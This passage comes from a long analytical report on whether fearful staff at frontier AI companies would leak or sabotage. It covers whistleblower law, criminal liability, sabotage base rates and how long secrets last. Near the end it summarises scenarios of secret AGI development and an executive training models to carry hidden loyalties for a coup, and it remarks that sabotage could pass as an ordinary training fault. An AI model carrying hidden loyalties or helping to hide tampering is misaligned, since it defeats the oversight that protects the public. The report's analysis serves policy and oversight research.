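The bill has been before Congress since May 2025. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and this bill may have been one of them. It was still pending on 5 November, according to *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (The Legal 500, 2026), and there is no sign that it has passed since. If it does not pass before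 the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Grassley would have to reintroduce it in a Senate where Democrats hold 56 of the 100 seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Several Democrats already sponsor the bill, so the change of majority may not hurt its chances.

A House proposal could affect SB 53 itself. A June 2026 draft combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte wrote the draft. Trahan's office counts the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the plan would replace with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December. Staff in California could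 gain if the federal protections resembled Grassley's, or lose if Congress blocked the state law and replaced it with something weaker.

### European rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report. Whistleblowers may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general models, has run its own reporting channel since November 2025.

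The directive covers breaches of law, not dangers in themselves. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law anyway.

Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public. An employee may go public if he has reported to the authorities and they have not acted properly within a set period, normally three months. He may do so at once if he reasonably believes that the public interest is in imminent danger, such as from a risk of irreversible damage, or that the authorities would not deal with the matter properly. Someone who sincerely expected a model to escape human control could argue that the damage would be irreversible, though no court appears to have considered this argument.

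Most staff at frontier AI companies work in California, and an EU rule is little help to an engineer dismissed in San Francisco. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, also outside the EU, but British law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a likely danger to someone's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. In exceptional cases it also protects disclosures to the press, so some of DeepMind's staff may have wider protection than their American colleagues.

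### Trade secrets and shareholders

A report warning about an AI model may contain trade secrets, and a company could sue over those even if it couldn't object to the warning itself. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people in the United States, including contractors, immunity from such claims if they disclose the secrets in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

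The immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation, so it may not help an evaluator who reports a lawful danger. It also protects against liability but not dismissal. California's general whistleblower law has an exception for trade secret information, as Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) records, so an employee who gave officials a secret document might be safe from a lawsuit over the secret and still lose his job. SB 53's own section on catastrophic risk, which protects covered employees, has no such exception.

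The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of securities rules. Staff at Google and Meta have long had this protection, and Anthropic's staff gained it when the company listed in November. An Anthropic employee who thought the company had told investors its models were safer than its tests showed could report that to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The act would not protect an employee who thought the models were dangerous but that the company had described the danger honestly. Anthropic's leaders have spoken a good deal in public about the risk of catastrophe, which makes it harder to accuse the company of deceiving shareholders about it.

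Courts have refused to extend Sarbanes-Oxley's protection to leaks. Two auditors at Boeing told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak controls on the company's accounts, and Boeing fired them. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the act did not protect them, because Congress had listed who could receive a protected report and left out the press.

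### One evaluator and four listeners

Suppose a company in California employs an evaluator to test models for catastrophic risks, and her results suggest that a new model can evade its developer's control. Her protection depends largely on whom she tells. The table compares SB 53 with the federal bill and the EU rules that would apply if she worked in Dublin.

| Whom she tells | SB 53 | Federal bill, if it passed | EU rules |
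|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act |
| The state attorney general | Yes | Probably | Yes, for a breach reported to the competent authority |
| A reporter | No | No | Only in an emergency or as a last resort |
| An outside research group | No | No | Much as for a reporter |

She is in a strong position if she tells her manager, because testing for these risks is her job and her results give her reasonable cause. She would be wise to do it in writing, since she may later need to prove that she made the report. SB 53 limits what the company may do to her, but it doesn't require her manager to agree with her or delay the model. The company may ignore what she found unless doing so breaks its published framework.

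She is equally safe from retaliation if she goes to the attorney general, and she doesn't need to try her manager first. Deciding what to attach is harder. If she also suspects a violation, such as a false statement about the model's safety, the federal trade secret immunity should cover confidential documents she sends to report it. If she reports only a danger, she might do better to describe her results without the technical details, or to see a lawyer first.

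If an employee gives confidential information to a reporter, the company can dismiss her and sue her for breaking her duty of confidentiality. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, sometimes including when they speak to the press, but a model's danger to the public is not usually a working condition. In practice, her best protection is that the company may never find out who she is, because California shields journalists from punishment for refusing to name a source.

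The outside research group could check her results better than any reporter, but she has no more legal protection for consulting it than for talking to a reporter, and its researchers may lack a journalist's right to keep her name secret. Her position is different if her employer has authorised the conversation, but they may later disagree about what it authorised, as Korbak and OpenAI do. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect the outside evaluators from retaliation either. The law therefore discourages consultation that could show whether an alarm is mistaken.

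The protection in the first row of the table might also apply to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. If they had reported a specific catastrophic danger internally and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, which would have to produce evidence it has so far kept private. But proposing an industry agreement or signing "Pacing the Frontier" may be too general to count as reporting a specific danger, and their contacts with Greenblatt would not count. None of them appears to have sued under SB 53.

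### What a leaker and a saboteur risk

The main federal computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, treats leakers and saboteurs differently. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to see information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. So an employee who copies a memo she is allowed to read has probably not broken this law, whatever she does with the copy.

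Deliberate damage is a separate offence, and permission to use the computer is no defence. The act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, which is close to how security specialists define sabotage. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if the loss reaches $5,000 in a year, and spoiling even a small part of a training run would cost far more than that. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT worker who had argued that his job allowed him to delete files, ruling that the job did not allow him to delete them in order to harm the company.

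Stealing a trade secret also carries up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. Giving a newspaper a memo to warn the public doesn't fit that description well. A leaker who gave away model weights or a valuable training method would be in much greater danger, since rivals could profit from them.

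Civil claims are easier to bring. A company can sue over a disclosed trade secret without proving that anyone meant to profit, and a court can double the damages if the act was wilful and malicious. A saboteur may owe the cost of the lost work, which could be tens of millions of dollars. Bankruptcy might not help him, because it generally doesn't cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury.

Most offenders receive less than the maximum sentence. Linwei Ding got one day less than a year on seven counts, each with a maximum of ten years. But people who commit sabotage for a cause can still get long sentences. Reznicek, one of the two women who damaged the Dakota Access pipeline, received eight years in 2021 after the judge applied a sentencing rule for terrorism. That rule requires intent to influence or retaliate against a government, so it would be more likely to apply to an employee who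 wanted to force Congress to act than to one who only wanted to delay a model.

In "Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century" (2013), a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. If frightened staff are like other potential offenders, they hold back more because they think the company would trace the damage to them than because the maximum sentence is ten years.

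### The defence of necessity

A saboteur on trial could argue that he broke the law to prevent something worse. Courts accept this defence of necessity in simple emergencies, such as when a hiker breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. A defendant in the federal courts of the western United States must show that:

- he faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser;
- he acted to prevent imminent harm;
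- he could reasonably expect his act to prevent it;
- he had no legal alternative.

The Supreme Court has said it is an open question whether federal judges can recognise the defence at all when Congress has not provided for it.

The most obvious problem would be showing that the danger was imminent. A prosecutor could read the jury Hubinger's and Coxon's own reassurances about existing models. Coxon's date for a possible loss of control is the end of 2027, which is soon by most standards, but courts normally take "imminent" to mean that there is no time to call for help.

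If rival companies would build the same system a few months later, the defendant could not easily claim that he expected to prevent the harm, as the third requirement demands. The fourth requirement is harder to meet now than it was in 2024, because SB 53 gives at least some staff a lawful way to report a catastrophic danger.

California's version of the defence, as set out in its jury instructions, also requires that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency. An engineer who had spent two years training the model would have trouble meeting that requirement.

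Climate activists have tested the necessity defence in American courts. In October 2016 a group closed valves in four states on pipelines carrying oil from Canada. Judges in North Dakota and Montana did not let the defendants argue necessity, and juries convicted them. A Minnesota court allowed the argument, but the judge acquitted the defendants before they could use it, because the prosecution had not proved that they damaged the pipeline. In 2019 a Washington State appeals court ruled that one defendant, Ken Ward, should have been allowed to put the defence to a jury. The climate defendants could point to harm that had already begun and to a large body of published science, whereas a saboteur at an AI company would be relying on a forecast on which experts disagree.

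### Whether protection and rewards change what people do

Economists have studied whistleblowers mostly in cases of fraud. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined lawsuits by shareholders of large American companies between 1996 and 2004. After removing the weakest cases, they traced who revealed each of the remaining 216 alleged frauds. Employees revealed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors revealed 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

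Rewards seemed to make a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In health care, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Much of the money in health care comes from the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers. Health care also differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person who spoke up was dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

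Later studies have isolated the effects of money and risk more cleanly. In "The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing" (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more complaints with the federal workplace safety agency when states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. These complaints were about safety, so they are closer to the situation of AI staff. The finding suggests that fear of dismissal keeps some people quiet, but unemployment benefits make little difference to an engineer with $10 million in shares.

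"Motivating Whistleblowers" (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants played employees who could report a manager for breaking the law at the public's expense. Rewards again made reporting more likely, and they did not noticeably displace moral motives. The prospect of public judgment increased reporting when the public understood the harm and reduced it when the public did not. If that carries over to AI companies, the wide attention to Coxon's thread may have done more to encourage staff to report dangers than a change in the law would.

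These studies do not directly address sabotage, and most concern conduct that was already illegal. Grassley's bill offers no cash reward, and the Legal 500 contrasts it with the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers. A reward would be hard to design for a danger that breaks no law, because there might be no fine to pay it from. The research supports a modest expectation that SB 53 and similar laws will bring in more reports from people who already want to speak but fear losing their jobs.

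### Use of the new laws so far

There appear to be no public lawsuits under SB 53's whistleblower section and no known European cases under the AI Act's equivalent. Both provisions are very new, and the person most likely to use them, someone who reports a danger and keeps her job, would leave no public record.

From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must report each year on the disclosures by covered employees that his office has reviewed, with names removed and the details combined, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The first report should show whether frightened staff have been using the channel the state created for them. It will not count warnings that stayed inside a company or came from staff who are not covered employees.

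## The view that there is little to explain

Disbelief, principle and fear are all answers to the question of what stops frightened staff from committing sabotage. The question assumes that the public would otherwise have heard of a case by now. That assumption may be wrong. Sabotage is rare in any workforce, few AI employees have both the fear and the access, and a company could keep a case to itself. The number of cases we should expect to know about is the product of three figures:

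known cases = person-years of frightened staff with access × yearly rate at which such people act × share of their acts that become public

A person-year is one person employed for one year. Nobody knows any of the three figures precisely, but if their product is well below one, zero is the most likely result even if all the frightened staff are sincere in their fear.

### How rare insider sabotage is

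Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 49 cases between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders set out to harm American organisations, or people in them, through the organisations' computer systems. The organisations were in essential sectors such as telecommunications, banking and government. The study left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information.

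Of the saboteurs in the study, 86% had technical jobs and 84% acted at least partly for revenge. In 92% of the cases a particular event, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion, triggered the attack, and 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organisation by then. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) examines 30 of the cases more closely. Every one of those insiders had felt let down over something they expected from the employer, such as a bonus, a promotion or unrestricted use of the company's computers.

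Frightened AI staff mostly don't fit this description. Dissatisfaction with company policy played a part in only 12% of the 49 cases, and Keeney and colleagues list no motive like protecting the public. Coxon resigned without any known grievance over pay or rank. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 was the kind of event that came before most of these attacks, but nobody has accused the three of damaging anything.

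According to Keeney and colleagues, 85% of the insiders had not considered how severe the consequences might be. Someone who wanted to delay a dangerous model would presumably think harder about the consequences than someone who had just lost his job, so the threat of prison may deter frightened staff more than angry ones.

The CERT researchers counted cases but did not calculate a rate. The United States had about three million people in computer occupations around 2000, so seven known cases a year is very roughly one per 430,000 people. At that rate, we would expect about 0.05 known cases in 20,000 person-years at AI companies. If the rate were ten times higher, we would expect about 0.5.

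The true rate is surely higher. The researchers found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and note that organisations often don't report an attack because the damage was small, the evidence was thin or the publicity would be embarrassing. Better figures are hard to find. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe personnel security, the discipline that deals with insiders, as immature and somewhat neglected, and say that much of its practice has little basis in evidence.

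A low base rate of sabotage is also compatible with the explanations based on principle and deterrence. Technicians seldom wreck their employers' systems, presumably because most of them think it wrong and don't want to go to prison. The base rate suggests only that AI staff need no special reasons to refrain. A sceptic can fairly reply that a technician who missed a promotion does not think eight billion lives are at stake. Insiders who acted out of conviction or worked with something they knew to be dangerous would be a better comparison.

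### Nuclear plants and the Manhattan Project

Insiders have sabotaged nuclear plants repeatedly, though not often. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. In 2012 someone, apparently an insider, tampered with a backup generator at the San Onofre plant in California. Bunn and Sagan think many such acts were meant to send management a message, not to release radioactivity. If so, the culprits resembled CERT's angry technicians.

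Rodney Wilkinson is a better example of an insider acting from conviction. In December 1982 he bombed the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town, where he had worked, on behalf of the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid. Nobody was hurt, but the attack delayed the plant's opening by more than a year. An insider with a cause can therefore decide on sabotage and succeed. But Wilkinson's movement approved of the act, whereas the main groups campaigning on AI risk condemn violence, and PauseAI rejects anything illegal.

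In August 2014 somebody deliberately damaged the turbine of Doel 4, a reactor in Belgium, and it stayed shut for more than four months. Investigators suspected an insider, but the authorities have never publicly identified a culprit, so the motive is unknown. It may have been a grudge or opposition to nuclear power. If an unidentified person sabotaged an AI company's work out of concern for safety, the act would not be counted as safety-motivated, because nobody could show why the person did it. The public at least knew that Doel 4 had stopped, since a large reactor can't leave the electricity grid unnoticed, but outsiders usually can't see a training run.

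The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the closest historical parallel, because some of its scientists came to fear what they were making. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Managers blamed some equipment failures on careless or disgruntled workers, but no scientist is known to have sabotaged the work out of fear of the bomb.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Two other physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, stayed and passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs was a committed communist. Hall had left-wing sympathies too, but he later said he had mainly feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb.

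Like AI staff, these men quit or leaked information rather than commit sabotage. The sample is smaller than 125,000, though, because most of the workers did not know what they were building and so could not have feared it. Hall's case also shows that an insider who fears a technology can still have a reason to spread it, if he fears a monopoly on it more. An AI employee who thought one company was about to gain unchecked power could leak model weights for the same reason.

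Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison. American investigators suspected Hall by about the same time, but their evidence came from secret codebreaking that the government did not want to reveal in court. It never charged him, and the public learned of his spying only in the mid-1990s.

### What zero cases can rule out

Statisticians have a shortcut for records that contain no events, known as the rule of three. Suppose each person-year carries the same small probability r of a known act of sabotage, independently of the others. The probability of seeing none in n person-years is then (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on r is the value that makes this probability 5%:

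(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For an assumed 20,000 person-years, the bound, which is the highest rate of sabotage that fits the record, is 0.015% a year. Among 10,000 staff, even this low rate would mean an average of 1.5 acts a year, with at least one act in about three years out of four. The true rate could be zero.

Public headcounts allow a rough check on the 20,000.

- Anthropic grew from just under 1,000 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, which amounts to some 5,000 person-years.
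- OpenAI grew from 770 people in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. If it has doubled every year since, as one of its researchers says it roughly does, it had about 6,800 by October 2026 and accumulated some 8,500 person-years.

The total is about 13,500 person-years, so the bound is 0.022%. That means at most 2.7 acts a year among the roughly 12,100 people the two companies would now employ. The estimate omits earlier years and other developers, but those are less relevant because most of the public alarm has come from these two companies and much of it is recent.

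The bound is loose because the companies have grown so fast. The number of acts it allows each year is three times the present staff divided by the past person-years. The 13,500 past person-years equal only about 1.1 years at the present staff size, so the bound is 2.7 acts a year. Counting only the staff with access to the models doesn't tighten it. If a tenth of them have access, the staff and the person-years both shrink tenfold and the bound is still 2.7. A decade without sabotage at a constant staff size would give a much tighter bound.

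The rule also assumes that the public would hear of every act. If only 30% became known, the bound on the true rate would be more than three times higher. In the example with 20,000 person-years, it would rise to 0.05%, or five acts a year among 10,000 staff.

### What the record implies about sincerity

Whether the lack of a known case should make us doubt the staff's sincerity depends on how often sincere believers would act. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. As before, an observer starts out 50% confident that the staff are sincere and expects safety-motivated sabotage only from sincere staff. Suppose that believers with the necessary access have accumulated 500 person-years. If r is the yearly chance that one of them acts and s is the share of acts that become public, the probability q of no known case is (1 − rs)^500. The observer's confidence should then fall from 50%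 to q/(1 + q).

| Believers who would act each year | Acts that become public | Chance of no known case | Confidence in sincerity falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 61% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 86% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | All | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 22% | 18% |

An observer who thinks one sincere believer in a hundred would commit sabotage each year, and that the public would always find out, should conclude that the staff are almost certainly insincere. Someone who puts the rate at one in a thousand should become only somewhat more doubtful. The two could agree on every fact about AI companies and still disagree about the staff's sincerity, because they hold different views of human nature.

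The figure of 500 person-years is plausible but may be too high. The copy of "Pacing the Frontier" made on the day of publication had 863 signatures from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a little over half of those people had spent a year seriously afraid and able to damage a model, the total would be about 500 person-years. Many signers probably lacked the access needed to damage one. With 50 person-years, even a rate of one in a hundred would reduce the observer's confidence only to 38%.

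There is little evidence on how often staff who sincerely fear the technology would sabotage it. One in a hundred would be more than 4,000 times the rough rate of known sabotage by American computer workers. But conviction can produce far more sabotage than office grudges do. The FBI's count of more than 600 crimes by the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front covers the same years as CERT's 49 cases, and far fewer people must have committed them. Those groups celebrated sabotage, however, and one in a hundred seems too high for staff whose community condemns it. If the rate is one in a thousand or less, the lack of a case is weak evidence that their fear is insincere.

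### Opportunity and detection

According to the Reuters story, OpenAI's main code repository let staff see many projects besides their own. Its density and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search through it. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, and that employees often modified them without always having the changes checked for safety.

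OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The employees who complained mainly feared theft by outsiders such as foreign governments, and the story does not establish how many staff could have damaged a model. But if people could change shared tools so freely, more of them may have been able to alter things than had access to the weights, which OpenAI says it keeps out of the main store.

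Sabotage at an AI company may be hard to recognise, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training the largest one, or nearly eight a day, and traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. One more failure would hardly suggest sabotage. But Meta's engineers had made recovery largely automatic and lost little time to the interruptions. Sabotage that looked like an everyday fault would therefore probably do little damage, while a company would thoroughly investigate anything that set it back by months.

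The CERT cases are a poor guide to how often saboteurs escape notice. Investigators identified the insiders even though three-quarters had tried to hide their identity or actions. But the study reports each culprit's job, age and motive, so it had to leave out culprits nobody found and sabotage everyone took for an accident.

Of the 30 insiders whom Moore and colleagues examined, 97% had drawn attention for worrying behaviour, such as conflicts with coworkers or absences, which their organisations ignored. A calm researcher who got on with everyone might give no such warning. Bunn and Sagan describe a "halo effect", in which managers assume that employees they like are trustworthy. They think organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite are especially prone to believe that insider threats happen elsewhere. That could well apply to an AI company with a strong sense of mission.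 But many frightened employees have signed letters under their own names, so a company that suspected sabotage would know whom to question first.

### What companies must disclose

A company that discovered sabotage could often legally keep it quiet. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Tampering with a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company would usually not have to report a ruined training run that hurt nobody. The reports are confidential, and the public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, beginning in 2027.

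Listed companies have a broader duty to disclose cybersecurity incidents, including damage to data as well as theft. They must do so within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule has applied to Anthropic since it listed in November, but it does not apply to OpenAI, which is still private. Anthropic is worth around $1.5 trillion, though, so losing a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars might not be material.

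OpenAI has kept a security incident from the public before. In early 2023 an outsider stole details about its technology from its internal messaging system. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 but had decided not to tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. Hundreds of employees therefore knew about the breach for about 15 months before the public did.

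### How long a secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a model of how quickly secrets come out. He wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing could not have stayed hidden. Let N be the number of people who know a secret and p the probability that any one of them gives it away in a year, by accident or on purpose. For a group of constant size, the probability L that the secret is out after t years is

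L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. He got about 4 in a million for the first two and about 245 in a million for the FBI. Using the lowest figure, he calculated that at most about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure.

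The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, one of Grimes's main critics, objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that Grimes used only secrets that came out, since nobody can list the ones that didn't. That would make p too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions, such as all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, when far fewer people were in a position to know. That would make p too low, and there is no way to tell which error is larger. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret in the usual sense. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed the three scandals had discovered the wrongdoing, not taken part in it.

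Other readers criticized the mathematics. One, in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), called the input values "completely unsupportable" and thought that removing the flawed parts left only a standard probability curve. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, accepted that his equations for groups of changing size were wrong, but said that his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant size. His later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected form. Even for groups of constant size, the model oddly caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know, because φ can never exceed one. This cap matters for a supposed hoax involving 411,000 people but hardly at all for a secret shared by fifty.

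Grimes's model implies that a secret is quite safe with a small group, though people cite him to argue that somebody would have talked. The table gives the chance that an act of sabotage would become public within two years, depending on how many people at the company knew. The last row applies his method to OpenAI's 2023 breach, which stayed secret for 15 months among at most about 770 staff, and gives a yearly chance of a leak per person (p) of roughly 1 in 1,000.

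| Source of p | 10 people know | 50 people know | 500 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes's lowest estimate | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| FBI forensics scandal | 0.5% | 2.4% | 21% |
| OpenAI's 2023 breach | 2% | 9% | 54% |

The OpenAI figure comes from a single case, and it has the weakness Hagen identified, because we know of the breach only through a leak. It may also be too low for 2026, when staff were more alarmed and reporters were looking for them. But an investigation of sabotage might involve only some security staff, managers and lawyers, who are used to keeping secrets. Prosecuting the culprit would usually make the case public, so a company that wanted to keep it secret would have to let the person go without charges.

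No evidence has emerged that any AI company has covered up an act of sabotage motivated by safety concerns. But based on the OpenAI figure, a single case known to 50 people would have about a 91% chance of staying secret for two years. Five separate cases, each known to a different 50 people, would have about a 61% chance of all staying secret for that long.

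## Whether insiders can be relied on as a safeguard

The lack of sabotage might reassure a security manager at a frontier developer. Frightened staff seem trustworthy and take their disputes to managers, legislators and the press, so the company has no reason to lock them out of their own work. The same fact could alarm someone who worries about what these companies may do later. If people who expect a catastrophe keep working today, they might also keep working when a project becomes truly dangerous, and nobody inside would stop or expose it.

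The lack of sabotage so far offers only limited reassurance, because the record is too short to rule out two or three acts a year at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. The companies also need controls on insiders who don't fear AI, such as Linwei Ding, who stole Google's secrets.

Insiders can obstruct a dangerous project without sabotaging it, by refusing to work on it or by telling someone. A person who would never wreck a model may still turn down an order or call a reporter, so the lack of sabotage doesn't show that staff would fail to act as a safeguard. Leaks and refusals are better evidence of whether they would.

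### Developing advanced AI in secret

Kokotajlo (2025) kept *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in draft for a year before publishing it on the blog of his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He defines AGI more strictly than OpenAI does, as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He saw a good chance that somebody would train one before the end of the decade, and the post describes what he expected to happen next.

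1. The company keeps the system secret for some months, because its leaders fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.
2. The system does much of the company's research, so only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff need to know about it.
3. A few dozen people have to work out whether the system can be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials decides which of their warnings to take seriously.
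4. Most likely, that group ends up with a misaligned system that it believes is safe. If the system does obey them, they have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the president early. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could then help discredit the leak. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

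He contrasts this project with Maven and Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China), two earlier secret Google projects that needed more people. Staff helped bring both to public attention in 2018. More recent leaks also suggest a large AI company can't keep such things quiet for long. Mills' sources described tests of unreleased models and arguments over whether to keep future ones internal, which is close to the situation Kokotajlo had in mind.

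But those leaks came from companies with thousands of employees. OpenAI's 2023 security breach suggested that each person who knows a secret has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a year. If N people know it for t years and act independently, the chance that it comes out is

1 − 0.999^(N × t).

The chance that at least one person talks within six months is about 86% for a group of 4,000 and about 2% for a group of 40. Each person in the smaller group would have to be about 34 times as likely to talk to raise that group's chance to 50%.

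Insiders might well speak out. People who thought their employer was endangering everyone would have a much stronger motive to reveal it than staff had to reveal the 2023 secret, which was an intruder's theft of some technical details. But the company would choose the forty for their loyalty. Past leaks show that people in big workforces talk, but they are very little evidence of how a small group picked for discretion would behave.

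The secret might also be harder to keep than Kokotajlo expects. He concedes that a company could hardly hide a system that had to learn from millions of customers. Another objection is that the scenario depends on one company pulling far ahead without its rivals noticing. If progress is steadier and several companies have similar systems, the public may learn of the capability from a competitor.

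To prevent all this without relying on brave employees, Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to develop AGI in secret, and he wants rules that would make such a promise hard to break. For example, once a company's models passed certain scores, it would have to publish how well its best internal systems perform and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them. It would also have to publish a safety case, a written argument that the system isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise the case on social media without prior approval. Kokotajlo used to oppose this much openness because he thought it would speed up the race, but he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could.

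His last proposal would let some employees who might otherwise leak information raise their concerns openly. An engineer who thought the safety case was weak could say so under her own name, and the company would have agreed in advance not to stop her.

### Seizing power with AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse illegal or unethical orders, and their reluctance has been an important check on power. AI systems that could do all these jobs and obeyed one person would remove that check. The report concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025, ones that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking.

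In one of its scenarios, the chief executive of an AI company replaces his researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the hidden loyalty to its successor, until the armed forces are using systems that will support him in a coup. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult to do today without anyone noticing, because hiding a loyalty in a prominent model takes a lot of technical work.

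Staff protect the public partly because executives need them. An executive with a plan that would harm the public would have to involve engineers who might refuse or disclose it, so staff can provide this protection without sabotaging anything. Automation would remove the protection even if employees were still willing to resist, because executives would no longer need their help.

Nobody is publicly known to have asked AI staff to help seize power, so we don't know how they would respond. Google's staff refused to support a military project they disapproved of. But the industry's largest show of staff power was the letter demanding Altman's return to OpenAI. The signers used that power to restore a chief executive against the wishes of the board that was supposed to oversee him. The board had not accused him of anything like planning a coup, but the episode is a reason not to assume that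 staff would side with overseers against a leader they like.

The changes to Grok's instructions are also discouraging, since it was users who noticed them. A hidden loyalty in a model would be far harder to spot than a few changed lines of text.

The leaks suggest only that a plan known to hundreds of employees would be hard to keep secret. They don't show whether a plan would leak if only a handful of people knew about it. Forethought treats whistleblower protection as a backup for when other forms of transparency fail.

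It puts more weight on security that applies even to the most senior executives. Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and the company would keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that anyone could detect later tampering. These measures would also obstruct a frightened employee who wanted to damage a model. Cutting the number of people with access would obstruct the employee too, but the chief executive would keep his access and have fewer colleagues watching him.

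Forethought also suggests training AI systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties and to alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. The AI systems would then take over the safeguarding role of the staff they replaced. This works only if whoever controls the training can't quietly remove the behaviour, so the safeguard still requires human auditors with access to the training data and, ideally, the code.

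### Ten worried employees

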